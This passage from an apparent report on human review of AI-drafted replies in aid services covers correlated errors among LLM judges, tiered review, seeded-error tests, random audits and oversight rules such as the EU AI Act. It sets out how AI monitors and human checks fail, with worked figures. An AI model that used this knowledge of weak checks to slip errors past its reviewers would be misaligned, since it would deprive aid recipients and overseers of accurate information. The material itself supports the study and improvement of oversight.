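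These three models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose one model checks another, and each errs in 80 of 1,000 such judgements. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 6 cases, and the second model would catch about 74 of the first one's 80 errors. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 49 cases, and the second model would catch only about 31. The figures would differ for aid messages, where there are many ways to be wrong.

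A different kind of checker may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, which are cheaper and faster automated judges. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing difficult cases from one judge to the other helped little. Weaker models do make different mistakes, but also more of them. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

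Still, an imperfect automated check can help a team decide what to read first. Suppose it flags half the wrong drafts and 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 40 of the 200 drafts, and 25 of those 40 are wrong. If the reviewers start with the flagged drafts and spend the rest of their 480 minutes on the others, they correct about 28 errors instead of 24. This small gain disappears if they come to treat unflagged drafts as already checked. Simple software that compares a phone number or fee with an approved directory may be a better check than another LLM, because it draws on different information.

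### Tiered review

Tiered review gives more time to outputs whose errors would do more harm. Suppose 40 of the 200 drafts concern high-harm subjects, such as medicine or deportation, and 160 concern low-harm ones, such as library opening hours. With 480 minutes, the team could spend 2.4 minutes on every draft, or 8 minutes on each high-harm draft and 1 minute on each low-harm one.

The comparison depends on how the catch rate rises with review time. For illustration, the table assumes that reviewers catch 20% of errors at 1 minute per draft, 50% at 2.4 minutes and 90% at 8 minutes, including the time to make corrections. It also assumes that a quarter of the drafts in each group are wrong, which gives 10 high-harm errors and 40 low-harm errors. In the last column, a high-harm error counts ten times as much as a low-harm one. The table leaves out errors that reviewers introduce.

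| How the team spends 480 minutes | High-harm errors left | Low-harm errors left | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| In tiers, all 40 high-harm drafts in the top tier | 1 | 32 | 42 |
| In tiers, 28 of the 40 in the top tier | 3.1 | 29.9 | 61 |
| In tiers, 20 of the 40 in the top tier | 4.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 |
| In tiers, sorted at random (8 of the 40) | 6.6 | 26.4 | 92.4 |

With perfect sorting, tiers leave 33 errors in total instead of 25, but only one high-harm error instead of five. This is better if a high-harm error is more than three times as bad as a low-harm one. A manager who tracked only the total would wrongly conclude that the review had got worse.

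With these figures, tiers reduce total harm only if at least 23 of the 40 high-harm drafts reach the top tier. If only half do, the team would do slightly better to spend its time evenly. With random sorting, tiers do much worse than even review, because most of the high-harm drafts then get one minute each.

Sorting by the person's original message is safer than sorting by the model's draft, because a draft that has missed a threat will look routine. Each day, staff can also give a few low-tier drafts the full eight-minute review to check whether dangerous cases are being missed. Doing this for five drafts would take 35 extra minutes.

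Reviewers who decide for themselves what to check may not prioritise the outputs where an error would do the most harm. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade wrongly, or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The first two are sensible ways to find errors, but neither puts the most harmful errors first, so the organisation has to set that priority.

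Labels also change how people work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that tagged some mammograms as "normal" and listed them separately for quick reading. Some radiologists used that software to read all the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to a different program for the rest, partly because the switch made discussion with colleagues easier. The researchers had to change their analysis as a result. In an aid team, a "low harm" label could similarly cut a one-minute check to a few seconds.

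### Narrowing the task

An organisation can also prevent errors before review begins by limiting what the model may answer. Under the strictest limit, the model picks from a set of approved replies and sends its choice unchanged. It can't invent a fee, though it can pick the wrong reply. Under a looser limit, it writes its own reply from approved documents, so it can combine several facts but may also leave out a warning. An organisation can also restrict the model to subjects where an error would do little harm, as the International Rescue Committee did when it kept the most sensitive questions away from its assistant.

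The case for narrowing rests more on reasoning than on measurements. *Development and Validation of the ATRAI Questionnaire* says that LLMs may be more reliable when they draw on external sources. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* contrasts medical AI tested for one narrow task with general-purpose LLMs, whose reliability can vary between clinical settings. Neither paper estimates how much errors would fall in an aid service.

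However, the effect on a team's day could be large. Suppose that approved replies cover 120 of the 200 questions and that the model gets only 5% of these wrong. If staff review all 120 drafts, they need 288 minutes and have time to write 27 more replies themselves, so 147 people get an answer. If they instead let the model answer those 120 questions unchecked, they can spend the whole day writing 68 replies to the harder questions. Then 188 people get an answer, but about six of them get a wrong one.

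With a spoiling rate of 2%, reviewing the 120 drafts would leave between three and four wrong and prevent only two or three errors. Reviewers could use that time to answer 41 more people, many with more serious questions. Skipping the review is therefore reasonable if a wrong reply on these subjects would waste someone's bus fare, but not if it could lose them a place in a shelter.

Staff have to check the approved text instead. Verifying 60 approved replies at ten minutes each would take ten hours, and somebody has to repeat the work whenever fees or addresses change. A mistake in an approved reply reaches everyone who asks that question until someone corrects it, whereas an error missed in a single draft reaches one person. However, one correction to an approved reply protects everyone who asks afterwards.

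The other weak point is questions that fall between subjects. A woman who asks when a police station opens may want to report her husband, or may be at risk of arrest if she goes there. Software that checks only the subject will treat her question as harmless and send her the opening hours.

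## Does requiring human review secure it, and how can it be tested?

An organisation can improve its review in all these ways and still not know how many errors it catches. The rules that aid organisations follow usually require someone to oversee an AI system, but rarely require anyone to measure this.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include some AI used in asylum, education and criminal proceedings. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the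 necessary competence.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. Awareness alone is weak protection, since wrong advice misled the doctors in the Pakistan trial despite their training. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty to enable awareness falls on the developer, although the organisation using the tool also contributes to the bias. A developer can add an on-screen warning but cannot know that the reviewer has 80 drafts waiting.

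For some systems that identify people by their faces, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately, but even this rule doesn't specify how accurate they must be.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

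Even then, the Act will cover only a small part of aid work. It applies to organisations established in the EU, and to others if people in the EU use their system's output. UN agencies also have legal immunities that make enforcement difficult. The high-risk list includes software that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits, but probably not a charity's chatbot that gives clinic opening hours. The European Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk.

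Aid organisations' own policies apply wherever their staff work. The ICRC's *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه* (2025), the Persian edition of its 2024 policy, comes closest to requiring evidence that human review works. It commits the ICRC to test AI systems fully before introducing them and to gather evidence that they are safe and effective, including from trials kept apart from real operations. It also requires effective human oversight where AI supports decisions that could harm people. If the safeguards are inadequate, the ICRC must reject the system or stop using it. One could read "effective" as requiring proof that reviewers catch errors, but the testing passage is about the AI system, and the policy describes its own guidance as aspirational.

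UNHCR (2025) requires an impact assessment at the planning stage, human oversight, and monitoring of how well a system performs. In *AI Approach*, on its website, UNHCR also promises to use AI "always with human oversight". These commitments require oversight to exist, but UNHCR's list of safeguards does not mention measuring how well reviewers perform, though monitoring could include this. OCHA's (2024) briefing note describes how AI could help with tasks such as drafting reports, but a briefing note does not oblige anyone to review an output.

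The human-in-the-loop guide from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy recommends regular checkpoints to reassess whether human review is "still meaningful", because AI tools change. This is good advice, but the guide does not explain how to assess this. Vinck and Pham want organisations to define review in operational terms. They argue that reviewers need authority to intervene, an understanding of the system's limits and access to records of inputs and outputs, and that affected people need a way to appeal. Reviewers could still miss half the errors even if all these conditions were met.

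Policies also do little about tools that staff use on their own initiative, and only 22% of aid workers surveyed in 2025 worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy (Nhando, 2026, *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*).

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a researcher on government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument has four steps:

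1. The policies allow governments to use fallible algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who approved the result.

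This could happen in aid work with the illustrative model that gets a quarter of its replies wrong. Few managers would let it answer refugees alone, but they might approve it if a person checks every reply, even though nobody has measured what share of the errors that person catches. If she catches 80% of them, 5% of the replies go out wrong, and if she catches 20%, 20% do, but managers would have approved the service for the same reason in both cases.

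The evidence for the second step is mixed. Officials in Telangana often accepted the algorithm's mistakes, and clinical officers in Kenya set aside a lot of good advice. But child welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong. Reviewers can catch errors under some conditions, but an organisation should not assume they will.

Even experts take shortcuts when they review AI output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who use AI agents to write code. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review and settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing an automated test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and interviews cannot show how many errors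 the developers missed. But the developers were mostly experienced and worked for well-resourced organisations, so an aid worker who reviews text outside her own field may well find oversight harder.

An Australian case illustrates the problem of blame. Nhando describes a child protection worker in Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft a report for a children's court. The report contained inaccurate information that played down the risks to the child, and the worker should have corrected it. But nearly 900 employees of the same department, 13% of its workforce, had accessed ChatGPT in the second half of 2023. The department had given them no training or ethical guidance on it, and disciplining one worker would not have changed how the others used it.

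### What a named reviewer adds

Supporters of oversight requirements reply that someone has to be answerable for a decision. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy says that person should be named because otherwise no one will catch a decision that goes wrong. Staehelin (2025), in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, a speech on behalf of the ICRC, insists that people must stay in control of decisions that affect others' lives, rights and dignity. A month later, humanitarian workers, researchers and company representatives at a symposium in Beijing agreed that nobody can shift legal and ethical responsibility to machines, according to the summary by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

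This reply is persuasive because a named official who missed an error can still correct it later, provided that she has the authority to reverse decisions and people can reach her through an appeal. If a family loses its rations because of a false match, she can listen to the mother, look at a document that the software never had, and put the family back on the list. She may also notice that the same mistake has affected three families in a week and ask her manager to suspend the tool.

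However, correcting an error after a complaint is different from catching it before release. A reviewer who catches only 30% of errors may still resolve complaints very well, but her organisation should not describe her as a safeguard against wrong replies. Green's criticism is strongest when an organisation cites having a contact person as proof that its outputs are safe. It is a weaker argument for removing the reviewer, because people would lose a way to get errors corrected and might gain nothing in return.

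Naming only the reviewer also puts too much responsibility on her, because she does not control the number of drafts, the quality of the model or the decision to send unread replies at the end of the day. The organisation should also name the manager who decides those things and hold that manager accountable for the overall error rate.

Green would still allow agencies to use human oversight, but he wants them to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their planned oversight works before they rely on either. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. An aid organisation has no electorate, so it would need to present its evidence to the people who use the service, local partners and donors.

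*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar framework for testing AI agents used in drug development. A company first assesses how risky a use would be without safeguards, so it cannot call the use low-risk just because somebody will check the output. It then tests human review as one of the safeguards in the whole process. The framework is based partly on interviews with 18 experts, and there is no evidence yet that it reduces errors, but this order of steps would suit aid organisations too.

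Gathering evidence takes staff time, which a small local organisation may not have. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend gathering more evidence when the risk is higher. An aid worker who proofreads meeting notes tidied up by AI hardly needs a formal test, but an organisation that uses AI to remove families from a food list needs strong evidence that its reviewers catch false matches.

### How to run a seeded-error test

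The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors among the outputs that reviewers check. Airport security services use the same idea when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. An information service could run the test as follows:

1. Collect errors that the model has really made, from complaints, audits or trials before launch.
2. Put similar errors into drafts that answer invented messages, so that nobody is waiting for those replies.
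3. Mix the drafts into the normal queue, where reviewers cannot tell them from the rest.
4. Mark each planted draft in the software, so that the system blocks it from release even if the reviewer approves it.
5. Count how many of the planted errors the reviewers detect and correct.

The fourth step needs its own trial before the test starts, because if the block fails, the organisation could send out dangerous advice that it wrote itself.

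In an illustrative test, reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors:

d = 42 / 60 = 0.70

With only 60 errors, luck has a large influence on the result. A rough 95% interval is

d ± 1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n)

where n is the number of planted errors. This gives about 58% to 82%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 57% to 80%. If the model produced 250 wrong replies and reviewers read them all, roughly 50 to 110 would still go out. To halve the width of the interval, the team would need about four times as many planted errors. With 240, a catch rate of 70% would have an interval of about 64% to 75%.

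Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove in real decisions, partly because the right decision may be unknown. In a seeded-error test, the organisers know the right answer from the start. The test cannot show whether a reviewer missed an error because of automation bias, tiredness or lack of knowledge, but a missed error has the same effect on the person who receives the reply whatever the cause.

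The test should also include drafts that staff have verified as sound. If reviewers introduce errors into 2 of 60 such drafts, the spoiling rate is about 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 11%. This matters most when the model is accurate, because reviewers can then spoil more drafts than they correct.

A short-staffed team can spread 60 planted errors over 20 working days, or three a day. If each check takes 2 minutes and each of the two or so daily corrections takes 10, the test uses about 27 of the team's 480 minutes of daily reviewing time. Writing believable errors also takes time. The team could save most of the correction time by having the software mark a draft as a test as soon as the reviewer rejects it, but she might then read the next drafts more carefully than usual.

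Managers should tell staff that tests happen, but not when. They should also explain that the results will inform decisions about workloads, training and the tool. Reviewers who expect to be punished for low scores have a good reason to warn each other about planted drafts.

### Matching the test to real work

An overall catch rate can hide large differences. The 60 planted errors might divide like this:

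| Type of planted error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the reply | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Wrong fee or address | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Missing safety warning | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |

The team planted equal numbers of each type, but the model may not make them equally often. If contradictions account for 20% of its real errors, wrong facts for 30% and missing warnings for 50%, the expected catch rate is

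0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.625

or about 63% instead of 70%. The missing warnings are also likely to be the most harmful errors. Better training might help reviewers notice them, but it could be more reliable to add the warnings to approved text, so that the model cannot leave them out.

A team should run the test at its busiest times as well as its quietest, because a test in a quiet training room would not show whether reviewers miss more errors when they are busy. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 errors on quiet mornings (80%) and 18 of 30 on busy afternoons (60%). If three quarters of the drafts arrive in the afternoon, the overall catch rate is about 65%. With only 30 errors in each group, chance could explain the gap, so the team should repeat the test before it changes the rota.

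Each language needs its own test result because the reviewers and the model's mistakes differ between languages. Reviewers might catch 90% of errors in Spanish and 50% in Somali, and an average of 70% would hide the difference. Planting 60 errors in each of the 11 languages of Signpost's early AI project would mean writing 660. A small team could begin with the languages in which it sends the most high-risk replies. If nobody on the team can write a believable error in a language, probably nobody can review that language well either, and the team should be wary of using the model there.

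Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. If 2% of the model's drafts are wrong, the 120 drafts reviewed in a day contain two or three real errors, and planting three more at least doubles the total. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers may miss fewer during the test than they usually do. Planting one error a day would reduce this effect, but the team would then need 12 working weeks to plant 60.

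If the team plants errors in the reviewers' queue, it measures only the reviewers. To test the whole process, it needs to plant them before the software sorts the drafts. Suppose it plants 100 errors this way, and 40 go out without review. If reviewers catch 42 of the other 60, they catch 70% of the errors they see, but the whole process stops only 42%. An organisation should test its sorting in this way if agents decide which conversations staff will see, as in the pilot in Mexico. It could send invented messages that hint at violence and count how many reach a person.

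Before the test, the team should decide what result would be good enough and what to do if reviewers fall short, such as giving them fewer drafts, restricting the model to easier subjects or switching it off. The team should repeat the test whenever its members, the model or the documents the model uses change substantially.

### Auditing what went out

A seeded-error test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An audit of a random sample of released outputs can find others. In the audit, staff check each output more thoroughly than the reviewer could, for example by phoning the office mentioned in a reply. The sample must include outputs that nobody reviewed. Complaints can't replace the audit, because many people never complain.

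Suppose the auditors check 300 random replies and find no serious error. The true rate could still be about 1%. If one reply in a hundred contained a serious error, the probability of drawing 300 without one would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. A quick way to find this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of outputs checked. A clean sample of 300 gives 1%, while a clean sample of 30 gives 10%, which is hardly reassuring.

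For a service that sends 200 replies a day, a serious error rate of 1% would mean that two people a day receive seriously wrong information. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a wasted bus fare, but not if a reply could send a refugee to the embassy of the government she fled. Auditors also miss errors, and if they would recognise only 80% of the serious ones, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

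At ten minutes per reply, auditing 300 replies takes 50 hours, more than the 40 hours the illustrative team has for reviewing each week. The team could instead check 30 replies a week for ten weeks, at five hours a week. If the model changed partway through, the team would have to start again, because the earlier replies would have come from a system no longer in use.

An audit and a seeded-error test are more useful together. If the audit finds many errors even though reviewers catch 90% of the planted ones, perhaps too many outputs go unreviewed, or the model makes a kind of error that nobody planted. If reviewers catch few planted errors but the audit finds almost none, the model is probably good and the reviewers' time may be more useful elsewhere.

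### Why approval rates prove little

Many organisations already have figures on how often reviewers approve or edit drafts, because the software records them automatically. These figures do not show whether the reviewers were right. Two illustrative teams can have the same approval rate and very different results:

| Out of 100 drafts | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts from the model | 10 | 30 |
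| Errors caught and corrected | 10 | 10 |
| Drafts approved unchanged | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong replies sent | 0 | 20 |

Edit counts have the same weakness. A reviewer may improve the greeting but miss a wrong address. If her manager sets a target for edits, she can meet it with trivial changes, such as moving commas.

Reviewing a high share of outputs is not enough either. According to Edwards and colleagues, staff at CARE International UK and at the Austrian Red Cross's asylum research centre review every AI output. The Austrian staff have corrected invented details, so their review catches some errors, but they would also need to know how many they missed to estimate a catch rate.

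Approval and edit figures can still give an early warning. If a reviewer who normally rejects 20% of drafts suddenly rejects 2%, a manager should find out whether the model has improved or the reviewer has stopped reading the drafts. Planting a few errors in the drafts could help the manager find out.

### Compared with what?

The organisation needs to compare human-reviewed AI with what people in a crisis would otherwise get, which may be a slower service or none. They seldom have access to a perfect reviewer, so that is the wrong standard for judging a catch rate of 70%.

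In the illustrative service, two people who check 120 AI drafts and hold back the rest send about 112 correct replies and 8 wrong ones in a day. If they write every reply themselves, they finish 68. If 5% of these are wrong, about 65 people get a correct reply and 3 get a wrong one. With AI, 47 more people get a correct answer that day and 5 more get a wrong one. AI with review is therefore better unless a wrong answer does more than about nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. It is clearly better for questions about opening hours, but it may well be worse for advice on deportation.

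The 5% is an assumption, and an organisation should measure it. Auditors can check a mixed, unlabelled sample of replies from staff working with and without AI. Without this measurement, the organisation may hold the AI service to a standard that its old service never met.

The comparison must also include review time. UNHCR conducts about 25,000 interviews a year to decide whether people qualify as refugees, averaging three hours each. It estimates that automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 hours a year, or one hour per interview. A reviewer who replayed the whole recording to check the transcript would spend three hours to save one. If she checked only the passages on which the decision depends, she might keep most of the saving but would miss errors elsewhere. However, UNHCR acknowledges that its current method, manual transcription, makes accurate records difficult, and that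 its refugee decisions suffer significant delays.

*Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024), an ICRC adviser's account of writing its AI policy, warns that organisations tend to count short-term savings, which should be weighed against the cost of AI experts, computing, training, staff time to assess safeguards, and dependence on one supplier. Suppose these cost the illustrative service as much as a full-time colleague writing replies eight hours a day. With that colleague and no AI, the team could write about 137 replies a day, more than the 120 it can check with AI. "AI or nothing" may therefore be a false choice if the same budget could pay for another person.

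When no such budget exists, turning the AI off also carries risks, because people who get no answer may ask a smuggler, a neighbour or a public chatbot with no reviewer. Vinck and Pham argue that organisations should usually not use AI without genuine safeguards, and Devidal describes a similar principle at the ICRC. This principle is most convincing for decisions that take something away from people. If an organisation cannot show that its reviewers catch false matches, it can leave the suspected duplicates on the list, which means handing out some extra rations. The principle is less convincing for general information, where refusing to use an imperfect tool may leave thousands of people without an answer.

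Devidal also wants organisations to offer an effective alternative to people who cannot or do not want to use AI. Comparing the two services would be useful, but the comparison would be unfair if people who choose the alternative have harder questions. It would be fairer to assign requests at random, as the Kenyan trial did with clinical officers, while keeping dangerous cases out of the experiment. Staff would then follow up with people in both groups to learn whether they got the right information in time to use it. They should include people who gave up waiting, because leaving them out would make a slow service look more accurate than it is.
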